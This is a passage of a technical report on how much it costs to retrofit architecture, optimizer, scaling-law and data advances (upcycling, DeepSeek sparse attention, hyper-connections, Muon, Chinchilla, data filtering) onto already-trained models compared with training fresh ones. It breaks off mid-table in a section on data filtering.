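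In *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues converted dense models, which have no experts, into mixture-of-experts models. They copied all the attention layers and replaced half of the MLPs with groups of typically 32 experts, each starting as an exact copy of the MLP it replaced. Only the router started from random weights. They then continued pretraining with the original settings, and the experts gradually diverged because the router sent them different tokens.

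If every token went to exactly one expert, the new model would at first compute the same thing as the old one. But the routing method used in most of the experiments lets each expert choose its tokens, so some tokens may go to several experts and others to none. The model's performance therefore drops at first and then improves, and the initial drop grows with the number of experts.

Upcycled models outperformed dense models that continued training for the same time when the extra compute was between 10% and 60% of the original pretraining compute. With very little extra training, they did no better. One vision model needed 13% extra training time to gain a percentage point of accuracy on an image-recognition test with upcycling, and 58% without it. Two upcycled T5 language models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests,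 after about 50% extra training.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues also trained a mixture of experts from scratch. In the language experiment, it caught up with the upcycled model after about 120% of the compute that the dense model's pretraining took. By then the upcycled model had used 220%, counting its dense pretraining, so the model trained from scratch matched it with about 55% as much compute. The researchers say the model trained from scratch learned faster because its learning rate was higher and its experts could specialize from the beginning.

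*OLMoE* (2024) gives further reasons for training from scratch. Its developers upcycled a 1-billion-weight model that they had trained on 2 trillion tokens, then trained the result on 610 billion more. They suspected that the old weights had settled into a range that suited a dense model and left little room to explore. An upcycled model also keeps some of the old hyperparameters and the original weights' initialization. They decided not to use upcycling for OLMoE itself.

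Other researchers have tried giving the experts a better start by fine-tuning copies of the model on different datasets and then merging them. *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, cites evidence that this works better than plain copying, but that the advantage shrinks as training continues.

Whether upcycling makes sense therefore depends on the holder's budget. For a model of Grok 4's size, a mid-sized company's budget is within the range where upcycling worked well, but the budgets of a research group and an open-model developer are far below it. Anyone able to spend more than the original run cost would probably do better to start from scratch. Many strong open models, including DeepSeek V3, are already mixtures of experts, so their holders can't get this gain.

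### DeepSeek's sparse attention

In standard attention, each new token attends to every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) lets each token attend to only 2,048 earlier ones, which is less than 2% of a 128,000-token text. A small extra network, the lightning indexer, scores the earlier tokens and picks the 2,048 most relevant. The indexer still scans the whole text, but it takes little compute because it has few heads and uses low-precision numbers.

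DeepSeek's team added DSA to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and describes the procedure in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It started from the base model and trained it in two stages:

1. *Warm-up.* The team froze all the old weights and kept standard attention running. For each token, it added up the attention scores of all the heads and trained the indexer to reproduce the resulting distribution. This took 2.1 billion tokens.
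2. *Sparse training.* The team switched on the selection and trained all the weights, so that the model could adapt to seeing only the selected tokens. The indexer continued to learn from the model's own attention scores. This took 943.7 billion tokens.

Together that is about 946 billion tokens. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), so the retrofit took about 6.4% as many. Training V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At that rate, adding DSA took about 170,000 GPU-hours, or $340,000 at $2 an hour. The real figure is probably higher, because the team trained on sequences of 128,000 tokens, and attention takes more computation per token on long sequences.

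DSA made the model cheaper to run on long texts and left its ability roughly unchanged. To check whether quality had suffered, DeepSeek gave the new model the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus. The two scored similarly on standard benchmarks and in blind user comparisons on Chatbot Arena, and the sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. The final V3.2 is much stronger than this experimental version, but it also received post-training that cost more than 10% as much as its pretraining, so DSA doesn't explain the improvement.

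The conversion may also need far less than the 6.4%. *GLM-5* (2026) describes adding DSA to another large model with only 20 billion tokens of sparse training, which would be 0.14% of V3's pretraining. The converted model performed close to the original on long texts, and after identical fine-tuning the two matched in training loss and on benchmarks. The GLM-5 team had an advantage that someone with only the weights wouldn't have, because they started from the end of mid-training and reused that stage's data.

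An even lighter option is to freeze all the old weights and train only a new component. *SparDA* (2026) does this with GLM-5.1, a model of 754 billion weights, adding a small component that predicts which tokens the next layer will select. On other models, a compact version of the component also reduced the work of choosing tokens. GLM-5.1 didn't get this saving because its existing indexer was already small, and making the component even smaller hurt accuracy.

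At Grok 4's cost of $490 million, the 0.3% share from the Llama 2 conversion would be about $1.5 million, which an open-model developer with $2 million could afford. DeepSeek's 6.4% share would be about $31 million, which a mid-sized company could afford but that developer could not. These estimates assume that the shares stay the same for larger models, and Ji and colleagues tested nothing larger than 7 billion weights.

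### Architectures tested mainly from scratch

DeepSeek's hyper-connections work is different, because the researchers presented it as a way of training new models. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running representation of each token, known as the residual stream. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams:

new streams = H × old streams + w × (layer output)

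Here H is a small matrix that mixes the streams, and w sets how much of the layer's output goes to each. Another set of numbers determines how the layer reads from the streams. If H is unconstrained, the signal can grow or shrink uncontrollably as it passes through many layers. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, constrained H so that every row and column sums to 1, which keeps the signal stable. They reported better performance and scaling in large training runs.

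In principle, hyper-connections are easy to add to a trained model. If H keeps the streams separate and the reading and writing weights are set suitably, the new model computes what the old one did. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) tried this on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*. They set up the new connections so that the models initially behaved almost as before, froze the original weights and trained only the new connections on instruction-following examples.

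The loss fell, but mixing the streams, which matters in pretraining, didn't help. During fine-tuning, H moved back toward leaving the streams separate, and forcing it to keep them separate lowered the loss further. With four streams, the loss was 1.35 with learned mixing and 1.33 without it, against 2.00 for the untouched model. Much of that fall probably came from adapting to the fine-tuning examples, because LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, did better on its own. The extra streams also slow the model down. Training the 7-billion-weight model took 38 hours with two streams and 49 with four. Unlike LoRA's additions, the new connections can't be merged into the old weights afterwards.

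So this experiment recovered none of the pretraining gain that Xie and colleagues reported. The gain may still be recoverable, since the old layers had no chance to adapt to several streams. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes a retrofit that trains all the weights of an existing encoder, a model that represents text instead of writing it. But the retrofit is meant to give different streams different training objectives, so it doesn't test whether the gain can be recovered. The missing experiment would add hyper-connections to a large language model, continue pretraining it for a long time, and compare the result with a fresh run.

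Replacements for attention show a similar gap between loss and benchmark results. Before training Solar Open 2, Upstage compared its new architecture with the old one on smaller models trained from scratch. The largest single change, linear attention in most layers with no separate encoding of word order, reached a given loss with 83% of the tokens. The complete new architecture did much better on benchmarks. It reached 55% on the MMLU knowledge test after 210 billion tokens, while the old one needed 671 billion, a 3.2-fold gain. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the gain was 1.8-fold. A small improvement in loss can evidently produce a large one on a benchmark, so a conversion could look nearly perfect by loss and poor on benchmarks.

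Upstage also tested how much the transferred weights helped a 200-billion-weight model. The version that started with the 5.69 billion transferred weights reached a loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while the version without them needed 21.5 billion, 1.7 times as many. The saving of 8.9 billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the 12 trillion that the full model then trained on. The advantage was still widening when the test ended, but whether it lasted through the rest of pretraining is unknown.

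Researchers have converted standard attention to linear attention in existing models, mostly by training the new layers to imitate the old ones and then training a little further. Upstage's team knows of no recent large model mixing linear and standard attention that was made this way. The mixed models it does know of, including those from the Chinese developers of Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax, all began with random weights, as did Olmo Hybrid.

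The table lists the conversions by the model researchers tested them on. Their compute figures are approximate because they are in tokens or training steps instead of FLOP.

| Architecture change | Retrofit cost | Compared with the original model | Share of the from-scratch gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head to grouped-query attention (T5 XXL) | 5% | Over 5 times as fast, 0.1 points lost | Unknown |
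| Multi-head to latent attention (Llama 2 7B) | 0.3% | Cache 69% to 87.5% smaller, 0.6 to 1.3 points lost | Unknown |
| Standard to sparse attention (DeepSeek V3.1) | 6.4% | Cheaper on long texts, about equal quality | Unknown |
| Standard to sparse attention (GLM-5) | Unknown (20 billion tokens) | About equal quality | Unknown |
| Earlier queries (Qwen3-0.6B) | Unknown (fine-tuning only) | Small loss of accuracy | Repaired 81% to 85% of the damage; a fresh run has none |
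| Dense to mixture of experts (T5) | 10% to 60% | Better than continued dense training | Ahead of a fresh run until about 120% extra compute |
| Standard to mostly linear attention (Solar Open 2) | No cheap retrofit; 12 trillion tokens of new training | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hyper-connections (OLMo-2) | Unknown (fine-tuning only) | Lower loss, but LoRA does better | None shown |
| Olmo Hybrid's architecture | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

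## Optimizers and scaling laws: gains that exist only in the next run

Optimizers and scaling laws, unlike attention layers, are not part of the finished model. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights and the amount of text it trains on. Developers use it before training to decide how large the model should be. Better optimizers and better scaling laws have each made some training runs about twice as efficient or more, but they do little for existing models.

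### What a better optimizer saves

After the model predicts a batch of text, the software calculates the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models until recently, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so weights with small gradients still change at a useful rate. It also applies weight decay, shrinking every weight slightly at each step to stop the weights from growing too large.

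A better optimizer reaches the same loss in fewer steps, so the run uses less compute. A model owner who switches to it after training faces the retrofit cost worked out earlier, 1 − 1/g, where g is the compute-equivalent gain. This is also the share of the original run's compute that the optimizer would have saved.

### Muon

Muon is the best-known recent challenger to AdamW. It treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each number separately. Like SGD with momentum, it keeps a running sum M of recent gradients. Any matrix can be written as

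M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the update in each direction. In ordinary training, a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so the model learns mostly along those. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. The inventors suspect that the weak directions matter for learning and that SGD and AdamW neglect them.

Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales M down and then applies this formula five times:

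X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This changes each strength x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ and keeps the directions the same. After five rounds, a strength of 1 becomes 0.70 and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.71, so a tenfold difference almost disappears.

Keller Jordan and collaborators developed Muon in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a 124-million-weight model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Muon raised the record training speed by 35%. Seven different people set the next 12 records, all using Muon. Jordan considers this better evidence than most optimizer papers, which often compare a new method with a badly tuned AdamW. In the speedrun, anyone who could make AdamW as good could take the record by switching back. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run AI agents on the speedrun, describes a newer track that fixes the model, architecture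 and data, so competitors can change only the optimizer and its settings. Most of them start from Muon.

Muon did not work unchanged on models larger than the tiny ones used in speedruns. Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, adapted it in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). They found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text, because the weights kept growing. Adding weight decay fixed this. They also corrected Muon's step sizes, which were too small for some matrices and too large for others, depending on the matrix's shape.

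They then trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion weights with each optimizer. They searched for the best AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, so the comparison does not favor Muon. The fitted curves, where C is compute, were:

AdamW: loss = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Muon: loss = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

Muon needed about 52% of the FLOP to reach the same loss, a 1.9-fold gain in compute efficiency. For a run the size of Grok 4, the 48% retrofit cost would be about $235 million.

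The gain at that size could be quite different, though. The largest of these models took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a millionth of Grok 4's compute. Muon's exponent is slightly smaller, so its gain would fall to about 1.1 at Grok 4's size if the curves continued unchanged. Rounding in the published exponents could by itself put that estimate anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5.

Other measurements give smaller gains. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan claims more than 30% better sample efficiency (how much the model learns from each token), with less than 3% added time. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) tested models of 100 million to 4 billion weights and found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.1 to 1.2 times. These estimates vary partly because loss changes very slowly with compute. On Moonshot's curves, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more compute,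 so tuning AdamW slightly better can erase much of Muon's gain.

Moonshot also trained two copies of a 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model on 1.2 trillion tokens each, one with Muon and one with AdamW. The Muon version scored 37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval, a coding test, and 19.8 against 16.1 on a set of mathematics problems. The two were almost equal on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, at 60.4 and 60.2, and the AdamW version was two points ahead on a set of reasoning tasks. The effect of a 1.9 gain measured by loss therefore ranged from a large improvement to a small decline, depending on the test.

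Muon also suits large developers better than small ones. It does its extra arithmetic once per step, so the arithmetic takes a smaller share of the time when each step processes more text. Liu and colleagues put the whole optimizer step at 1% to 3% of the time taken by the rest of the training step. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which trained small models, the Muon calculation took more than half of the training time. Muon won every main comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language on equal training time. Muon was also more sensitive to poor settings. On the study's measure of validation loss over the run, a single randomly chosen configuration fell short of the best result by an average of 13.7% with Muon and 7.5% with AdamW.

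Processing more text per step, in larger batches, also lets a developer spread each step over more chips and finish sooner, but AdamW becomes unstable when batches are very large. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active for each token, on a trillion tokens. With Muon, the team could double the batch size and still get a lower loss than with AdamW, without AdamW's sudden jumps in loss. A developer with a hundred chips rarely needs batches that large.

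Moonshot used Muon to pretrain Kimi K2, the predecessor of the model that Cursor later continued training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models pretrained with Muon.

### Muon after pretraining

Fine-tuning is the cheapest place to try a new optimizer on an old model. Liu and colleagues took their two 16-billion-weight models and fine-tuned each with both optimizers, on the same open set of instruction-following examples:

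| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | MMLU | HumanEval (coding) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Muon | 55.7 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Muon | AdamW | 50.2 | 52.4 | 64.9 |
| AdamW | Muon | 55.3 | 53.7 | 62.1 |
| AdamW | AdamW | 52.0 | 53.1 | 64.6 |

Fine-tuning the AdamW-pretrained model with Muon instead of AdamW raised its MMLU score by three points but lowered its GSM8K score by two and a half, which is no clear improvement. When the team repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, another company's open model, fine-tuning with Muon gave slightly lower scores than AdamW on three tests and a score four points lower on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues concluded that Muon is more useful in pretraining, and called the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers a significant barrier to using the many existing models pretrained with AdamW.

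The mismatch also affects people who have a model pretrained with Muon. In the table, such a model scored five points lower on both MMLU and HumanEval when fine-tuned with AdamW than when fine-tuned with Muon. Anyone who doesn't know which optimizer the developer used has to check the documentation or try both.

Muon's one practical advantage for the holder is that it uses less memory, because it keeps one running average per weight where AdamW keeps two. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) calculates that this saves about 14 gigabytes when fine-tuning all of Llama 2 7B, which can determine whether the job fits on the holder's hardware. With LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, Muon was 1.1 to 1.2 times slower than Adam.

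Muon's advantage in pretraining may not survive fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that once the pretraining data is large enough, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning. The larger the model, the fewer tokens per weight it took for AdamW to overtake. They explain this with the ratio of two quantities, the gap between the model's score for the correct token and its scores for wrong ones, and the spread of the wrong scores. A model with a larger ratio is disturbed less by fine-tuning, and Muon gives the larger ratio when data is scarce, AdamW when it is plentiful. This doesn't fit easily with Moonshot's table, where the model that used Muon throughout did best. If Li and colleagues are right about the largest models, the next run would gain less from Muon than the loss suggests.

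Fine-tuning is short, so these results don't show what happens when a model's owner switches to Muon for a long stretch of continued pretraining. Even if the switch worked perfectly, the retrofit cost would be 10% to 48%, depending on which measurement of the gain is right.

### How to split compute between weights and text

Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for the best split. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different one, known by the name of the model they trained to test it, Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compare the two. Kaplan's rule, in their version,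 is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

so most of any extra compute goes into a bigger model. The Chinchilla rule starts from a formula for the loss:

L = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term is the error from having too few weights, and the second is the error from having too little text. No model can get below 1.69, because text is not fully predictable. Minimizing L for a given C makes N grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55, so a developer with ten times the compute should roughly triple both.

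The two rules give similar advice for small runs and very different advice for large ones. The last column is the gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule, by Gundlach and colleagues' formula:

| Compute | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.4 billion weights, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion weights, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 220 billion weights, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7 |
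| 10²⁶ FLOP | 34 trillion weights, 480 billion tokens | 330 billion weights, 50 trillion tokens | 130 |

The last row extrapolates the formula far beyond the experiments behind it, and nobody trains a language model with 34 trillion weights on so little text. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's team made its error by using small models, leaving some weights out of the count, and using the same warm-up period for runs of every length.

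DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. The loss formula gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. By the same formula, the best split of compute between weights and tokens could have reached Gopher's loss with a quarter of the compute.

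This discovery did not improve Gopher's existing weights. DeepMind could have trained Gopher further, since by the formula most of its error came from too little training text. But Gopher has four times as many weights as Chinchilla, so each extra token would have taken four times as much compute. By the formula, Gopher would have needed about 450 billion more tokens to match Chinchilla, a retrofit cost of 1.5. DeepMind could train Chinchilla from random weights with less compute than that, and Chinchilla also takes much less compute to run.

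The optimizer formula would have put the compute needed for a retrofit at only 1 − 1/4, or 75%. It assumes that continued training adds to the old compute, which does not hold here because the model is the wrong size for its data.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The gain from Chinchilla's rule is scale-dependent, meaning it varies with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, asked how much of the progress in training language models is scale-dependent too. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

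Researchers trained a transformer of 3.6 million weights with and without each of several well-known changes and measured how much compute each version took to reach a fixed loss. Changing the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the model at a manageable size, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using AdamW instead of SGD reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer MLP design by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

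Gundlach and colleagues also compared whole models. If the separate gains multiply, four changes that developers made to the transformer after 2017 should together give a gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. The full set of changes, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, should have given 21.7 but gave 7.9. The researchers compare measuring each gain separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit, and that would exaggerate the newer engine's contribution.

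A gain of 7.9 is far from 22,000. Published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to 75.8, still nearly 300 times too small. So the team trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, up to 29 million weights, adjusting the learning rate to each size. The loss above the floor, which they put at 1.9 for their text, fell as follows:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

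Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its lead over the LSTM grows with compute. The transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach the loss that the team used for the earlier comparisons, and the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. To reach a lower loss, the transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the LSTM needs 29 times as much. Based on the exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

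Most of the other changes did not behave this way. A transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. SGD and AdamW also scaled in almost the same way, which suggests that an optimizer's gain may be about the same for small and large developers.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

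| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms, which add. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. The total is still 6.5 times short of 22,000, and the team suggests that better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements could explain the rest.

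Earlier versions of the paper, and articles that quote them, have different figures. Epoch AI's newsletter cited gains of 6.3 and 26 for the transformer, which are 7.9 and 29 in the current version. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, announced it with a share of 91% instead of 88% because the curves in that earlier version extended further, to 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

### How much the extrapolation can bear

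The largest of these training runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 3,360 rests on extending the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. The curves fit the measured points very closely, but small errors in the exponents grow as the curves are extended. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the formulas' coefficients held fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but they consider this test less informative because it also changes the loss at sizes they measured. The scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain either way.

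The LSTM might also scale better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years finding the best way to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Other studies disagree about how common scale dependence is. One found that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, while several others found that the scaling exponent barely changes between architectures.

Epoch AI's newsletter post, which gives its author's own views, describes the argument as plausible but warns against relying on a single paper and calls the extrapolation heroic. The paper takes its estimate of the gains from better data from the literature and leaves out post-training. The post's author thinks data may explain a lot, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He guesses that software, meaning algorithms and data together, makes training about 10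 times as efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives about 2.1 times a year, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the higher one includes post-training.

Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence. They give mixture of experts a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two papers with higher estimates, 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰, and both find that the gain rises with compute. The two papers disagree about how steeply it rises, but if either is right, the largest of the supposedly constant gains belongs in the scale-dependent group. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works poorly on small models, because the method needs some successful attempts to reward and a weak model produces too few, though it acknowledges that nobody has measured this cleanly. It also mentions a paper in which filtering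 the training data helps small runs but not very large ones.

Using an earlier version of the MIT figures, Forethought calculates that training became 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

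The notes draw two consequences for policy. Some proposals would limit the size of training runs, for example to 10²⁴ FLOP, and also restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, a limit on size would hold up better than its supporters assume, and the research restrictions would be less necessary. Other proposals would let runs keep growing while slowing algorithmic progress. This would be harder than it seems, because scale-dependent improvements are easier to notice in larger runs. For example, at today's scale even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

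Forethought is cautious about predicting future progress from this, because larger runs may allow improvements that nobody could find before. Progress at today's sizes is therefore a poor guide to what will be available at 10³² FLOP. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without extra hardware, could be less likely if past progress depended on growing compute, or more likely if much more can be discovered at the next scale.

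The MIT paper adds that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same series doesn't improve at all when measured against dense transformers with the constant gain of 2. A published rate of "algorithmic progress" therefore doesn't show how much a new recipe would help someone whose model is already a transformer.

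### The same recipe is worth less to a small developer

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the methods together may have made training at 10¹⁶ FLOP only about 20 times as efficient, while hardware improved about 32-fold over a decade by Moore's law. Much of the 20-fold gain came from the transformer. For a small developer who already used transformers in 2017, the four later changes made training 1.33 times as efficient, not counting better data.

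Scale dependence also raises the bar for a fresh run. The earlier thresholds for beating a held model apply to the gain at the new run's size, which may be much smaller than the gain a frontier laboratory reports. If the gain grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it is proportional to C^0.39. The gain would then have to look far larger at the frontier before a small run could overtake the held weights. For a held model the size of Grok 4:

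| Budget | Gain needed at the size of the new run | Same discovery's gain at Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | about 5,000 | about 140,000 |
| Open-model developer | about 250 | about 2,100 |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 | about 230 |
| Mid-sized AI company | about 3.5 | about 6 |

These figures are only illustrations because they extrapolate an exponent from tiny models to very large ones. The two columns would be equal for a scale-independent discovery. But anyone with a copy of a large laboratory's weights gets the full scale-dependent gain already built into them, whatever their budget.

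Small developers are also less likely to make such discoveries themselves. An algorithm with a better exponent can look only slightly better than the old one in a small experiment, or even worse, and pull ahead only in runs that the experimenter can't afford. The opposite also happens. Epoch AI's post quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A research group that tests recipes on models of a few million weights may therefore discard a good idea or keep a bad one, and only a larger run would reveal the mistake.

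## Data mixtures and continued pretraining

Developers also use small runs to choose their pretraining text, and here too the results can change with scale. But unlike a new optimizer, new text can add knowledge to a finished model through further training. Some data discoveries can therefore be applied to an existing model with little compute, while others take nearly as much as a new run.

### What a data discovery is

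Most pretraining text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One dataset of text extracted from its pre-2023 pages contains 240 trillion tokens. Much of this is spam, menus and broken formatting, so developers filter it, sometimes keeping only about 1%.

Data discoveries include better ways to filter text and to weight its sources. The Pile, an older public dataset, mixes 22 sources, including scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, and a developer could give any of these a larger share. The order of the training data matters too, and many developers now start with broad web text and move to better text in later stages. Developers also train on synthetic text written by a model, often a stronger one.

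To test such a change, researchers usually train the same small model from random weights on each version of the data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens that its filter picked from three web datasets. These models did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection. They also beat models trained on text picked by a well-known rival filter, but the paper calls that comparison inconclusive because the two filters used different language models to grade the text.

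Loss is an awkward way to compare datasets, because a model trained on textbooks will predict textbooks well whatever else it can do. Researchers therefore either measure loss on a fixed collection of other text or use benchmarks. Benchmark scores can also mislead, because training on text that resembles the questions raises them.

### How much progress has come from data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count all gains that extra compute can't explain, including those from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for a large fraction of this progress. His main example is Qwen3, which is far more capable than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He credits Qwen3's larger training set, which contained a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions,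 whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests that.

He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell data made by human experts, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he can tell. This is weaker evidence about pretraining, because much of that money pays for example answers and practice environments, which developers use in post-training. Millidge describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes", based on his experience in the field.

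Epoch AI's newsletter post accepts much of this argument but questions whether better data can explain all of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and tenfold progress a year would make the later recipe about a million times as efficient. Synthetic text could explain part of that, but some studies tried to exclude models trained on it and still found very fast progress. The post concludes that scale-dependent algorithms must also have contributed. The two explanations can overlap, since better data might change how fast the loss falls with compute.

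Steven Byrnes tried to divide up the gain in one concrete case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Nanochat, an open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100s, for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper, and Byrnes suggests this split:

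600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the chips) × 8 (better data)

GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected set of educational pages. Byrnes guessed how to divide the cost savings among the different factors. The total saving comes from Karpathy's cost figures, and the hardware factor comes from an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year. The other three factors have to multiply to the remaining 100, and Byrnes says he didn't check them in detail. GPT-2 gained nothing from these savings because its weights haven't changed since 2019.

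As a cleaner test, Millidge proposed training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. The Dwarkesh Podcast published a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Its team picked one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, looked for the best model size for each, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newest model recipe a gain of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the progress, while Byrnes's guess, leaving out hardware, was a little under half.

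Together, the two raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is less than the 44 obtained by multiplying their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. As with the MIT measurements of changes to the transformer, combining separate gains exaggerates the total.

The choice of tests also affected the result. The Pile did worse than the earlier Reddit-based dataset, probably because patents and legal opinions help little with easy questions in English. The experiment left out synthetic text and text from human experts, which the large laboratories use heavily. The largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute. The team notes that much research on models has gone into making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and small runs barely show the benefit of that work.

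### Filtering matters less in large runs

The Dwarkesh Podcast team suspected that data quality also matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text and rubbish alike. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this idea. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
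|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
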